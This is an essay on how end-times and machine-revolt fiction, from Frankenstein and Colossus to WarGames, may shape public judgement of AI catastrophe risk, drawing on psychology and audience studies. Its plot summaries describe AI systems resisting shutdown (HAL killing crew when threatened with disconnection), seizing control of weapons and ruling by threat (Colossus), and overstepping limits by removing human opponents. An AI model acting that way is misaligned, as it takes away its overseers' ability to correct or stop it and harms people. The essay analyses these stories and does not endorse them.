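# The apocalypse and AI uprising in popular culture, from Left Behind to Skynet, and their influence on how AI risk is judged

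## How a story can change the way people judge a danger

Most people know two pictures of the end of the world from popular fiction. One is the biblical end times, which the *Left Behind* novels set in the present day. The other is the revolt of the machines in *The Terminator* and its sequels, where a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity. People who argue about artificial intelligence often bring up *The Terminator*. Some blame it for making audiences fear AI far more than they should, while others think it made the fear seem ridiculous, so that anyone who warns about dangerous AI now sounds as if they have watched too much science fiction.

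AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This could happen without armed robots. A small group might use an AI system to help design a pathogen. A system might pursue a goal its developers never meant to give it and resist their attempts to stop it. Governments and companies might hand so many decisions to machines that people could no longer take them back. Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is.

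Risk perception is how likely, how bad and how urgent people judge a danger to be. It can change a good deal even when the danger itself stays the same.

### Four things a story might change

A film could change how people picture an AI catastrophe, including who causes it and how it begins. It could also change how likely they think one is, how much they worry about it, and what they will support or do about it, such as backing a law, voting differently or changing careers. Any of these can change without the others. Someone can leave the cinema with a vivid image of metal skeletons and the same view of the odds as before. Someone else can think a catastrophe is likely but not worry about it, because there seems to be nothing to do.

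A survey question about "concern" combines several judgments. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) measured some of them separately. They showed short scenarios about AI to 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person saw 15 scenarios from a list of 71, which included "AI considers humans as a threat", and rated how likely, how risky and how beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did, but less risky. So a study showing that a film changed how likely people think a danger is doesn't show that the film changed how risky they think it is.

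Brauner and colleagues also note that people who think a technology is useful tend to think it is safe, a pattern seen across many technologies, including gene technology and nuclear energy. If this holds for AI, a film that only made AI look sinister and useless might raise the perceived risk without giving viewers a new reason to expect a disaster.

### Availability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often in first or third place in English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of 152 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, and people seem to have mistaken that ease for frequency. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "availability" for this habit of judging how frequent or probable something is by how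 easily examples come to mind. It usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. In another of their studies, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other, and 80 of 99 wrongly judged that the list had more names of the sex with the famous people.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can recall one. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge the probability of such an event by constructing a scenario that leads to it from the present, and think the event probable if a compelling scenario comes to mind easily. A film supplies such a scenario. They wrote that many readers must have felt that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film that showed one vividly. They were appealing to readers' own experience. None of their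 ten experiments, which concerned words, names, sums and diagrams, measured the effect of a film.

Availability predicts that someone who has just seen *The Terminator* will judge an AI uprising, in which machines turn on their makers, to be more likely. The effect may not last. In the paper's neighbouring example, seeing a car overturned by the side of the road makes an accident feel more likely for a while.

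But the paper also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Once people have one compelling scenario in mind, they find it harder to think of others, particularly ones that end differently. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of flood plains in which managers appeared to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they had to worry about. They also imagine a clinician who decides that a patient will not attempt suicide because he does not resemble any suicidal patient the clinician has met. A viewer could likewise decide that a chatbot is not dangerous because it does not resemble Skynet. An uprising of armed machines would then seem more likely and every other kind of AI catastrophe less likely, and the theory does not predict which change would be larger.

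### Cultivation

George Gerbner and his team at the University of Pennsylvania looked for the combined effect of thousands of programmes. Their cultivation theory holds that long exposure to screen stories slowly shifts beliefs about the real world. For *Violence Profile No. 11*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) coded the violence in 1,674 television programmes from 1967 to 1979, noting who hurt whom and which kinds of character became victims. They then compared heavy and light viewers' beliefs about crime, safety and other people, to see whether heavy viewers' answers more closely matched the world shown in television drama.

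Among white people, those who watched a lot of television expressed more mistrust than the rest, while among non-white people, heavy viewers expressed less. The two groups were therefore closer in their views among heavy viewers, a pattern the team called mainstreaming. They also found that people in high-crime areas, whose surroundings resembled what they saw on television, were more susceptible than others to its message that the world is mean and dangerous. They called this resonance.

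On this theory, whether a person has seen *The Terminator* matters much less than how many hostile and helpful machines they have watched over a lifetime. Watching mostly hostile ones should leave a general sense that machines turn on their makers. Resonance would make the effect stronger in people who already have some reason to distrust technology, such as a worker whose employer has just replaced half the office with software. Mainstreaming would bring the views of enthusiasts and pessimists closer together the more they watch.

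The theory applies less well to films than to television. Gerbner and colleagues thought that most viewers watched television drama without selecting particular programs, a fair assumption when three networks dominated evening viewing in America. But people choose which films to see, so those who watch many films about AI tend to be people who like them.

### Transportation

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, argued that how much a story changes a person's beliefs depends on how absorbed the person is in it. They called this absorption "transportation". A transported reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings are all focused on the story, and the reader temporarily loses touch with facts that contradict it. They expected such a reader to argue against the story less, to take in its events almost as first-hand experience,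 and to grow attached to the characters and therefore to their beliefs.

Green and Brock tested this mainly with a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The story never argues that malls are dangerous or that such patients need supervision, so readers have to draw those conclusions themselves. Students filled in a 15-item questionnaire on how absorbed they had been. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half gave higher estimates of the frequency of stabbings than the less absorbed half, though the gap was modest (11.35 against 10.26 on the index). In the second, 69 students were asked to go back and circle anything in the story that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, compared with more than ten for the others.

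They also varied the story's label. Some students read it as a newspaper report, others as magazine fiction, and in a third experiment with 274 students, some read it as a physician's dream. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed people were or what they believed afterwards.

So a viewer gripped by *The Terminator* should come away closer to its outlook than one who found it silly, and knowing that it is fiction should protect neither of them much. But transportation moves people towards whatever beliefs a story implies, and this film implies at least two: that machines could try to exterminate humanity, and that a few brave people could fight back. A viewer who absorbed the second might leave feeling that humanity would cope.

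Appel and Richter (2010), in *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion*, argued that stories are most persuasive to people with a strong disposition to seek out emotion. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 undergraduates, found that readers who were more absorbed in a story also thought it more realistic, but did not show which came first. This link might matter for a film whose special effects have aged. On how long any change lasts, Green and Appel (2024), reviewing the research, write only that stories change people "at least temporarily".

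### Filing the danger as fantasy

If the film made people laugh off the danger, that needs a different explanation, which has less support from psychology. The idea is that people store what they learn from fiction separately from what they know about the world. Having seen *The Terminator*, they would class a machine revolt with vampires, and when a scientist described a real danger from AI, they would recognise it from the film and dismiss it. AI safety writers call it generalising from fictional evidence when someone treats an invented event as an observation about the world. People who dismiss the scientist make the reverse error, because they treat the existence of the fiction as evidence against the danger.

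Green and Brock cite evidence for and against the idea that the mind stores fiction apart from fact. Work by Potts and Peterson in 1985 supported it, but Gerrig and Prentice found in 1991 that readers of fiction seemed to take even false assertions, such as "mental illness is contagious", into their beliefs about the real world. Green and Brock's own experiments, in which stories were labelled as fact or fiction, also count against separate storage. In the first three, many students could not say afterwards which they had read, so the label may not have registered. In the fourth, students had to confirm the label before reading. Only one of the 84 fiction readers then got it wrong, and fiction still changed beliefs as much as fact did. However, both stories used in these experiments could have happened, and readers might treat a story about a killer robot from the future differently.

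The other claim is that the film makes the real danger seem unreal. Separate storage can't explain this, because a film stored apart from beliefs about the real world would leave a viewer's opinion of real AI unchanged. For viewers to laugh at a real warning, it has to remind them of the film, and the resemblance has to make the warning less credible. If this happens, someone who has seen *The Terminator* will picture the danger vividly but think it less likely, worry less about it, and perhaps feel embarrassed to support any measure that sounds like a plan to stop Skynet. The evidence on storage does little to show whether people react this way.

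### What each kind of evidence can show

If a one-off survey found that people who watch films about AI worry about AI more than people who do not, that would not show that the films caused the worry. Suppose a town has 1,000 people and films change nobody's mind about AI. Half of them follow technology news, and of these, 60% watch AI films and 40% worry about AI. Of the other half, 20% watch AI films and 10% worry. Within each half, viewers and non-viewers worry at the same rate. Across the whole town, however, 32.5% of viewers worry, compared with 20% of non-viewers, because viewers are more likely to follow technology news.

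| | Viewers | Worried viewers | Non-viewers | Worried non-viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow technology news | 300 | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| Do not follow it | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Whole town | 400 | 130 (32.5%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |

The survey would still find that 32.5% of viewers worry, compared with 20% of non-viewers. The whole gap arises because followers of technology news make up three quarters of the viewers but only a third of the non-viewers. This is a selection effect, a link between watching and believing that arises because certain people choose certain stories. Selection can also hide a film's influence. If people who were already frightened avoided such films, a survey might find no gap even though the films frightened everyone who saw them.

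Researchers can remove this problem by comparing people who are otherwise similar, provided they know which traits to match. In 1977 testimony archived by the public radio network MPR (1977), Gerbner reported that heavy viewers felt more at risk than light viewers "in the same demographic groups". If those groups were based on age and sex, neither trait explains the difference. Matching people by age and sex would not help in the invented town, because it would not account for technology news. A hidden factor of that kind is plausible. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT and took more interest in politics saw AI as riskier.

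A before-and-after survey asks the same people twice. In the invented town, it would find 32.5% of viewers worried both before and after the film, so the film's apparent effect would disappear. Green and Brock ran a small study of this kind, recording 50 students' beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story about the mall. Prior beliefs did not predict who became absorbed, but absorption did predict how far some of the beliefs shifted. Gerbner and colleagues followed students over a year and reported that the heavy viewers had become more apprehensive. The method's weakness is that other events between the two surveys can also change people's answers, including, for a big film, the news coverage of it.

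Random assignment deals with that too. A researcher tosses a coin to decide who watches the AI film and who watches something else. In the invented town, each group of 500 would contain about 250 followers of technology news, and about 25% of each group would worry. Any difference between the groups too large to be chance would be due to the film.

Green and Brock's fourth experiment comes close to this design. They assigned some students to read normally a story about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe, and others to read it while looking for words too hard for a fourth-grader, which reduced their absorption. On a seven-point scale of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the normal readers averaged 4.86, the word-hunters 4.65, and students who had read an unrelated story or none 4.50. This is decent evidence that absorption causes some change in belief, but the change was small and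 the researchers measured it in the same session.

An experiment this short cannot test cultivation, because researchers cannot assign people a lifetime of viewing. Also, if a film frightened a quarter of its audience and made another quarter scoff, the average might show no effect even though both complaints about *The Terminator* would be true.

Anecdotes about powerful viewers are another kind of evidence. For example, a head of government watches a film and afterwards changes a policy. A survey of 1,000 people would miss this, though that one viewer may matter more than all the others combined. But an anecdote offers no comparison. Advisers, opponents and events were also influencing the leader, and nobody knows what the leader would have done without seeing the film. People also rarely record the times when a leader watches a film and changes nothing, while the stories of change are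 easy to remember, so the availability heuristic makes such changes seem more common than they are.

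## Machine revolts and the biblical end times in popular culture before 1983

By the time Skynet appeared in 1984, writers had been telling stories about creations that turn on their makers for more than 160 years. The early stories have no computers or nuclear war, and the makers usually bring the trouble on themselves. American evangelicals had also turned biblical prophecy into bestselling books and films about how the world would end. In the 1970s, a rumour about a computer in Brussels combined the two kinds of story.

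### From Frankenstein to Colossus

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student, Victor Frankenstein, brings a creature to life, finds it hideous and runs away from it. The creature teaches itself to speak and read and tries to befriend people, who drive it off. It kills Victor's little brother, and later his best friend and his bride. It says it was gentle until everyone, starting with its maker, rejected it. Victor agrees to build it a mate, but tears the unfinished body apart because he fears the pair's descendants might threaten humanity's existence. The novel already contains the fear that a creation could multiply and displace its makers, though its only creature is made of flesh.

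Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, had the same worry about machines. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived and published a dialogue about it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in 1862. The next year the newspaper printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, with the pocket watch evolving from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He thought usefulness to people drove the evolution of machines, much as natural selection drives that of animals. Since people keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, he predicted that humans would become the inferior race.

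In Butler's letter, people lose control without an uprising, because every day more of them spend their lives tending machines. He expected the machines to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, people's servitude had begun. He was at least half joking, as he also regrets that courtship between steam engines seems remote. Even so, his letter comes closer than any of the later stories here to an AI catastrophe in which people hand over so much control that they can no longer take it back.

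Butler built the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). *Butler and Mesopotamia*, a reader's letter to a newspaper on Papers Past, cites a 1901 preface in which Butler named his own letter as the first part of the book. In the novel, a traveller finds a country whose people once destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, after a professor convinced them that machines would supplant humanity. The authorities are appalled to find the traveller carrying a watch.

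The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. He took it from *robota*, the Czech for forced labour, at his brother Josef's suggestion. His robots are artificial people of flesh and blood that an island factory makes as cheap workers. Soon they do most of the world's work, humans stop having children, and governments buy robots as soldiers. A visitor named Helena pities the robots and persuades a scientist at the factory to make them more like people. Some of these robots come to resent their masters. Robots everywhere then revolt and kill every human except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

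Several people share the blame. The factory's director wanted to free humanity from toil, Helena wanted the robots to have souls, and the shareholders wanted dividends. With the robots already surrounding the building, the commercial director says that nobody at the factory ever really controlled its output, because the whole world was demanding robots. An audience could take this as a warning about robots or about how employers treat workers, and the second may have seemed more pressing when the play opened in Prague in 1921.

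Isaac Asimov, an American who began writing robot stories in 1939, was tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers. He thought engineers would build safeguards into a robot for the same reason that they put handles on knives, and he called the fear that they would not the "Frankenstein complex". In "Runaround" (1942) he stated three laws that his fictional manufacturer builds into every robot:

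1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first two.

Things still go wrong in Asimov's stories, usually because of how the laws interact. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. There is danger near the pool, and the manufacturer has strengthened the robot's third law, which makes it protect itself, because the model was expensive. The weak order draws the robot towards the pool and the strengthened law drives it back, so it runs in circles at the distance where the two balance. One of the men has to walk out into deadly heat so that the first law will override both. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines run the world economy and quietly remove their opponents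 from positions of influence, reasoning that humanity would suffer without the machines. Asimov's heroine, a robot psychologist, concludes that humanity has lost its say in its own future, even though there has been no revolt, and she is pleased.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL predicts that a part in the antenna will fail, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. The astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips. It kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation before the other, Dave Bowman, switches it off. An Associated Press round-up of AI films, which WTOP carried, describes HAL as killing the astronauts "maliciously". Arthur C. Clarke's novel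 of the same name, which he wrote alongside the film, explains HAL's behavior differently. HAL was designed to report information accurately, but mission planners ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men. This conflict caused HAL to make mistakes, and it killed because it was threatened with disconnection.

While HAL controls a single ship, the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) controls America's nuclear missiles. The government gives it control on the theory that a machine without emotions will never start a war by mistake. Its designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Within hours of being switched on, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, and the two computers ask to communicate. As Hackaday's *Computers of Fiction* (2024) recounts, the president agrees because he hopes to learn about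 the Soviet machine, and the Soviets presumably agree for the same reason. When the two governments grow nervous and cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country, and one destroys a Soviet town. The governments restore the link, and the merged system announces that it will rule the world, end war, and kill anyone who resists.

Colossus's creators asked it to prevent war, and it does so by taking over from the people who might start one. It can do this only because they gave it control of the missiles and deliberately left themselves no way to take it back. Unlike Čapek's robots, it is not driven by a grievance. It never worked under bad conditions, and there are only two machines of its type.

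This changed what viewers had to believe to find the danger plausible. Čapek's audience had to imagine millions of artificial workers with feelings, while the audience of *Colossus* needed only a computer and a missile silo, which both already existed. Control Data Corporation supplied about $4.8 million worth of computer equipment for the film, according to its credits as reported by Hackaday. If people judge the probability of a disaster by how easily they can imagine how it would happen, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, *Colossus* should have made a takeover seem more probable than *R.U.R.* did. It should also have made Butler's slow, peaceful version harder to think of. These are predictions from the theory, however, and box-office figures or reviews could not confirm them.

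### The order of events at the end of the world

The other line of stories starts with the Book of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Defusing Revelation's Violent Predictions* (1995), Christian tradition holds that an elder of the persecuted church in Asia Minor dictated it on the Greek island of Patmos in A.D. 95. In the book, plagues and wars devastate the earth, and a beast rules over it. Nobody may buy or sell without a mark on the right hand or forehead that bears the beast's name or number. The number is 666, which the article says might be a code for the emperor Nero. Christ then defeats the beast and reigns for a thousand years, and the last judgement follows.

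Modern prophecy writers use a sequence of end-times events that evangelicals assembled from several parts of the Bible, not just Revelation, as Panchenko (2017) notes in *The Beast Computer in Brussels*. The thousand-year kingdom comes from Revelation, the great tribulation from a speech by Jesus in the Gospels, and the removal of believers to heaven from one of Paul's letters to the Thessalonians.

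John Nelson Darby, a nineteenth-century preacher, supplied the best-known arrangement. He divided history into seven eras, or dispensations, so this way of reading the Bible became known as dispensationalism. Its account of the end runs roughly as follows:

1. **The Rapture.** Christ suddenly takes all true believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind.
2. **The Antichrist.** A leader who poses as a peacemaker gains power over the whole world. Some versions have him rise before the Rapture.
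3. **The Tribulation.** Seven years of war, famine, plague and persecution follow.
4. **The mark of the beast.** During these years the Antichrist's government makes everyone take a mark in order to buy or sell. Those who accept it are damned, and those who refuse it risk death.
5. **The Second Coming.** Jesus returns, defeats the Antichrist and begins a thousand-year reign on earth.

Other Christians read the same passages differently. In one rival version that Panchenko describes, the Tribulation comes first and believers have to live through it. Many churches reject the scheme altogether.

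Cyrus Scofield, an American minister, did much to popularize Darby's order of events. His *Reference Bible* (1909) printed notes explaining the dispensations below the scripture, so readers who looked up a verse also found the interpretation. By the 1970s many authors assumed this order. Christianity Today's *Books in Review* (1974) covered nine new books on prophecy. The first six almost all agreed that the Rapture would come before the Tribulation, and one took this order for granted.

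### Lindsey's bestseller and *A Thief in the Night*

Hal Lindsey, a former campus evangelist in California, brought dispensationalism to people who had never opened a Scofield Bible. He and C. C. Carlson wrote *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) in the slang of the time and matched prophecies to the news. They interpreted the founding of Israel in 1948 and its capture of Jerusalem's holy sites in 1967 as signs that the end was near. According to an article from the National Endowment for the Humanities, the book was the best-selling nonfiction book of the 1970s, with ten million copies in circulation by the end of the decade. Sales passed 28 million by 1990 and reached an estimated 35 million by 1999.

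Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* presents computers as a rival way of predicting the future. It mentions programs that tried to project humanity's prospects, then the many people who were turning to astrology and witchcraft. In the film version, narrated by Orson Welles, computers became part of the prophecy. *Refiner's Fire* (1978), a hostile review in Christianity Today, complained that the film identified "computer banks" and nuclear warheads with scripture. The review also said the film cited statistics and opinions so quickly that viewers would accept them involuntarily. This was a guess about the audience, much like those people later made about *The Terminator*.

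The National Endowment for the Humanities article examined readers' responses to the book in 81 Amazon reviews and comments from an online discussion group. Evangelical readers took the book as a true account of current events. Some remembered being terrified, and one had nightmares about a Russian invasion. An unhappy teenager had found the thought of leaving the earth thrilling. Other readers had found the mass-market paperback on shops' science fiction shelves and enjoyed it as a fantasy. The article reports that none of them had been moved to act. In Green and Brock's experiments, the label "fiction" made little difference to what readers believed afterwards, whereas here the way people read the book seems to have mattered a good deal. But people who already expected the Rapture read it as prophecy, and many reviewers were describing their teenage selves decades later, so the reviews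 can't show how much the book itself changed anyone's mind.

*A Thief in the Night* (1972) turned the same scheme into a horror film. Its heroine, Patty, goes to a liberal church and thinks this makes her a Christian. She wakes one morning to find her husband gone and hears on the radio that millions of people have vanished. A United Nations emergency government called UNITE orders everyone to take a mark, three rows of the binary number for six. Patty refuses to take the mark or to turn to Christ. UNITE's officers chase her onto a bridge and she falls to her death. Then she wakes up, relieved that she was dreaming, and hears the same report on the radio.

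The film cost $68,000, and churches showed it at evangelistic events, often to children. By the late 1980s, its producer estimated that 100 million people had seen it, and its director claimed about four million conversions. Both figures come from the people who made it, so they are better evidence of its reputation than of its reach. The film scholar Heather Hendershot wrote in 2010 that evangelicals who grew up in that period often named it as a source of childhood terror. Larry Norman wrote its theme song in 1969. Patheos quotes the song's line "you've been left behind", a phrase the *Left Behind* novels of the 1990s later used.

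### The Beast in Brussels

Some Christian storytellers combined machine revolts with the biblical end times. In *Six-Hundred & Sixty Six* (1972), the Rapture comes while scientists, soldiers and officials are trapped in a secret computer complex inside a mountain. In the view of the film blog B&S About Movies, it took some inspiration from *Colossus*. A story about a computer in Brussels reached far more people, because many of them thought the computer was real.

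In the usual version of the rumour, which Panchenko reprints, a "Dr. Hanrick Eldeman", chief analyst of the Common Market, unveiled a computer called the Beast at a crisis meeting in early 1974. It filled three storeys of the headquarters and could program itself. It would give every person on earth a number of three groups of six digits, to be used for buying and selling, and a laser would tattoo the number invisibly on the forehead or the back of the hand. Some of the setting was real. The Common Market's foreign ministers had met in Brussels in November 1973 over the oil crisis, and in June 1974 a shop in Ohio sold the first item with a barcode, a pack of chewing gum.

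The origin of the Beast computer story is still disputed. The fact-checking site TruthOrFiction.com, in *"The Beast," a Supercomputer in Belgium*, traces it to Joe Musser, a Christian author. *Christian Life* magazine ran the story in August 1976 and three months later received a letter from Musser, who said he had invented the computer for a novel and for the screenplay of *The Rapture*, a film by the Pentecostal preacher David Wilkerson. He said he had watched people pass the story on as fact for three years. The film's promoters had printed mock newspapers with realistic reports, including one on the computer, and disclosed that they were fiction only in small print by the copyright notice.

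Panchenko calls this a "false trail" and says he found no factual evidence for it. He thinks someone at the Southwest Radio Church in Oklahoma City invented the standard version in 1975, and names its pastors David Webber and Noah Hutchings as the most likely authors. But *The Beast Computer of Brussels*, an undated scholarly abstract, supports Musser on the main point. It says that Wilkerson's 1972 film featured a gigantic computer in Brussels called "the Beast", and that evangelical networks were reporting the computer as fact within months.

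The film is the likelier source. If it did feature the computer in 1972, the radio church cannot have invented the story three years later, though its pastors may well have reworked and spread it. TruthOrFiction.com also reports printed versions from 1973, which would fit a 1972 origin. But Musser made his claim in a letter written after the rumour had spread, and Panchenko looked for evidence to support it and found none. A surviving copy of the film or of one of the mock newspapers would be much better evidence than these later accounts.

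The rumour's later history is better documented. Mary Stewart Relfe, an evangelical writer from Alabama, repeated it in her bestseller *When Your Money Fails* (1981). She found 666 almost everywhere, and according to Deseret News' *Having a Devil of a Time with 666 Lore*, her candidate for the beast was President Sadat of Egypt. Panchenko traces translations of her book to Greek monasteries and to Russia. In 1987 a revered monk on Mount Athos warned that the computer in Brussels had nearly swallowed up all the countries. Orthodox groups in Russia later cited the story in campaigns against barcodes and taxpayer numbers, and church leaders had to address the matter.

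If Musser told the truth, this is a clear case of people mistaking an invented event for a real one and acting on it. It is weaker evidence that fiction can create a new fear, because the people who passed the story on already believed that someone would one day force a number on everybody. They learned from the story only that it was happening now. The Beast is also a tool of the Antichrist rather than a machine that rebels, though the political scientist Michael Barkun, as ForkLog quotes him, wrote that for some conspiracy theorists "Antichrist and computer became virtually interchangeable".

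### Whether anyone could have stopped it

In *The Late Great Planet Earth*, nobody can prevent the end, because God has decided on it. Readers can still change where they will be when it comes, since believers leave before the worst begins. The historian Paul Boyer, as summarised in the National Endowment for the Humanities article, thought that such beliefs shaped American foreign policy late in the Cold War, because there seemed little point in signing arms treaties if the end was inevitable. That is his interpretation of people's motives, and it would be hard to test. Not every evangelical treated prophecy as a fixed timetable. Christianity Today's *Billy Graham Views the End Times* discussed Graham's book on the four horsemen using Scrooge's question to his last ghost, whether he was seeing things that will be or only things that may be.

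The disasters in the machine stories mostly follow from somebody's mistake. Victor Frankenstein could have looked after his creature, HAL's planners could have told the crew the truth, and Forbin could have left himself a way to switch Colossus off. A viewer who takes these stories seriously has a reason to want people to be more careful. But no Rapture rescues the careful people in these stories, so they die along with everyone else, and the characters tend to see the mistake only when it is too late to correct. Forbin's colleagues secretly try to disarm the missiles, but Colossus notices, detonates two in their silos and kills the crews.

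## Disaster films whose effects were measured, on nuclear war in 1983 and climate in 2004

The disaster films whose audiences researchers have studied most closely are about nuclear war and climate change. *The Day After* (1983) shows a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming sets off a sudden ice age. Activists, politicians and scientists argued about how each film would affect public opinion before it was shown, which gave survey teams time to question people in advance. Neither film has a hostile machine in it, but these studies are the nearest comparison for a film about an AI uprising.

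### *The Day After* and what people expected of it

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, in a tense year of the Cold War. In the film, nuclear missiles hit Kansas City, and people in the nearby university town of Lawrence sicken and die from radiation. The script leaves open who fired first. Overpeck (2012) recounts in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* that the film-makers turned down the Defense Department's help because it insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, more than half of American adults, while Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) put it at over 80 million in *Before and after the day after*.

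The movement for a nuclear freeze, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, obtained advance copies of the film and organised viewing parties. Conservatives also expected the film to sway viewers, and were alarmed. The publisher of *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria", and the preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime for supporters of nuclear deterrence. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch it alone, and one group of doctors kept the next day free for distraught patients.

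The expected panic didn't happen, and the hotlines for upset viewers stayed mostly quiet. Some viewers did leave the room during the attack, and the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them. Some children said they would rather die than live through a nuclear war, while others asked when the film was supposed to get scary. Six months later, one high school senior told the *New York Times* that the film had something to do with how they would vote. Another student said his friends had talked about it for a few days and then grown bored.

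### Worry changed and policy views did not

Crossen and colleagues conducted random nationwide telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. A gap of a few hours leaves little time for other events to change people's answers. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for the freeze was no higher after the film than before. This is probably the same study, since one of the Crossen paper's authors taught at the university. Overpeck also cites a poll reported in *Time* in which more people backed President Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and more thought nuclear war unlikely.

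The *Time* poll counts against the theory of availability, though a magazine's report of one poll is weak evidence. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested that a vivid film about nuclear war makes such a war seem more probable, but people apparently thought it less probable after this very vivid film appeared. The wider trend doesn't support the theory either. Powell found in a master's thesis that Americans' fear of an imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared.

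Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the polls had asked about the wrong things by concentrating on government policy. They surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and had less desire to survive one. Their feelings about such a war were more passive, and they had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

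People felt less able to make a difference but more inclined to try, which is odd. One explanation is that stating an intention in a survey takes no effort. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera... action?*, a study of a climate documentary, describes a sense of agency as one of the most important factors in whether people act on environmental problems. If the same holds for nuclear war, many of these people probably never acted on their intentions. Overpeck reports that some viewers joined freeze groups or marched, but hundreds of thousands of people had already marched in New York in June 1982, so it is hard to say which of the later marchers the film recruited.

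Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. They attribute this to the widely reported controversy over it, but real events might also explain it. Three days after the broadcast, the first American Pershing II missiles were arriving in West Germany and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. A survey that spans those weeks cannot separate the effect of the film from that of the news. Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also mislead, because if a film and the argument about it reach everybody, the two groups may differ little even though both have changed.

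The film upset many people but did not change opinions on the freeze, partly because support had little room to grow. Some 1982 polls had already put it as high as eight in ten. A similar share of people doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a treaty, and the film did not address that doubt. Both sides agreed that a nuclear war would be horrible but disagreed about how to prevent one. Secretary of State George Shultz, appearing on ABC straight after the film, could therefore argue that it supported the administration's policy, because deterrence existed to stop such a war.

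A television news programme followed two families. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda meant to make Americans disarm, while the Bartons, who supported the freeze, called it a slap in the face for the complacent. Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, and each kept its original view.

### *WarGames* and a viewer who could give orders

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas in June 1983. A teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer, which has been put in charge of America's missiles, cannot tell the game from a real attack and nearly launches the missiles.

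Reagan watched the film at Camp David that weekend. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), the president retold the plot the following Wednesday at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers. Members of Congress disliked giving an intelligence agency so much power over civilian systems, and a 1987 law moved much of that work to a civilian bureau.

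Kaplan's account supports the claim that the film led Reagan to ask a question that started a review, but it can't show that the directive depended on the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that networked computers were open to intruders, and the screenwriters consulted him. Through the film, the president heard a warning that specialists had been giving for years. In the summer of 1983, the press also reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. That news would have worried officials even without the film.

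Reagan responded to only part of the story. *WarGames* is about the danger of letting a computer control nuclear missiles at least as much as it is about hackers, but the directive dealt with intruders and information security. It contained little about keeping machines away from nuclear weapons.

Reagan saw *The Day After* a few months later, and it had much less effect on what he did. In his memoirs, which Overpeck quotes, he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and made him resolve that there must never be a nuclear war. He sped up missile defence research, but he had announced that programme in March, before either film came out. He also kept placing new missiles in Europe. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

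One likely reason for the difference is that *WarGames* raised a question on which Reagan had no settled view and which a general could answer within a week. He had held firm views on nuclear strategy for years, much like the Levys and the Bartons. His position also mattered, because he could order a review without persuading anybody else, whereas a change in millions of voters' views affects policy only once politicians respond. But Reagan's reaction is very weak evidence of how the film affected the rest of its audience.

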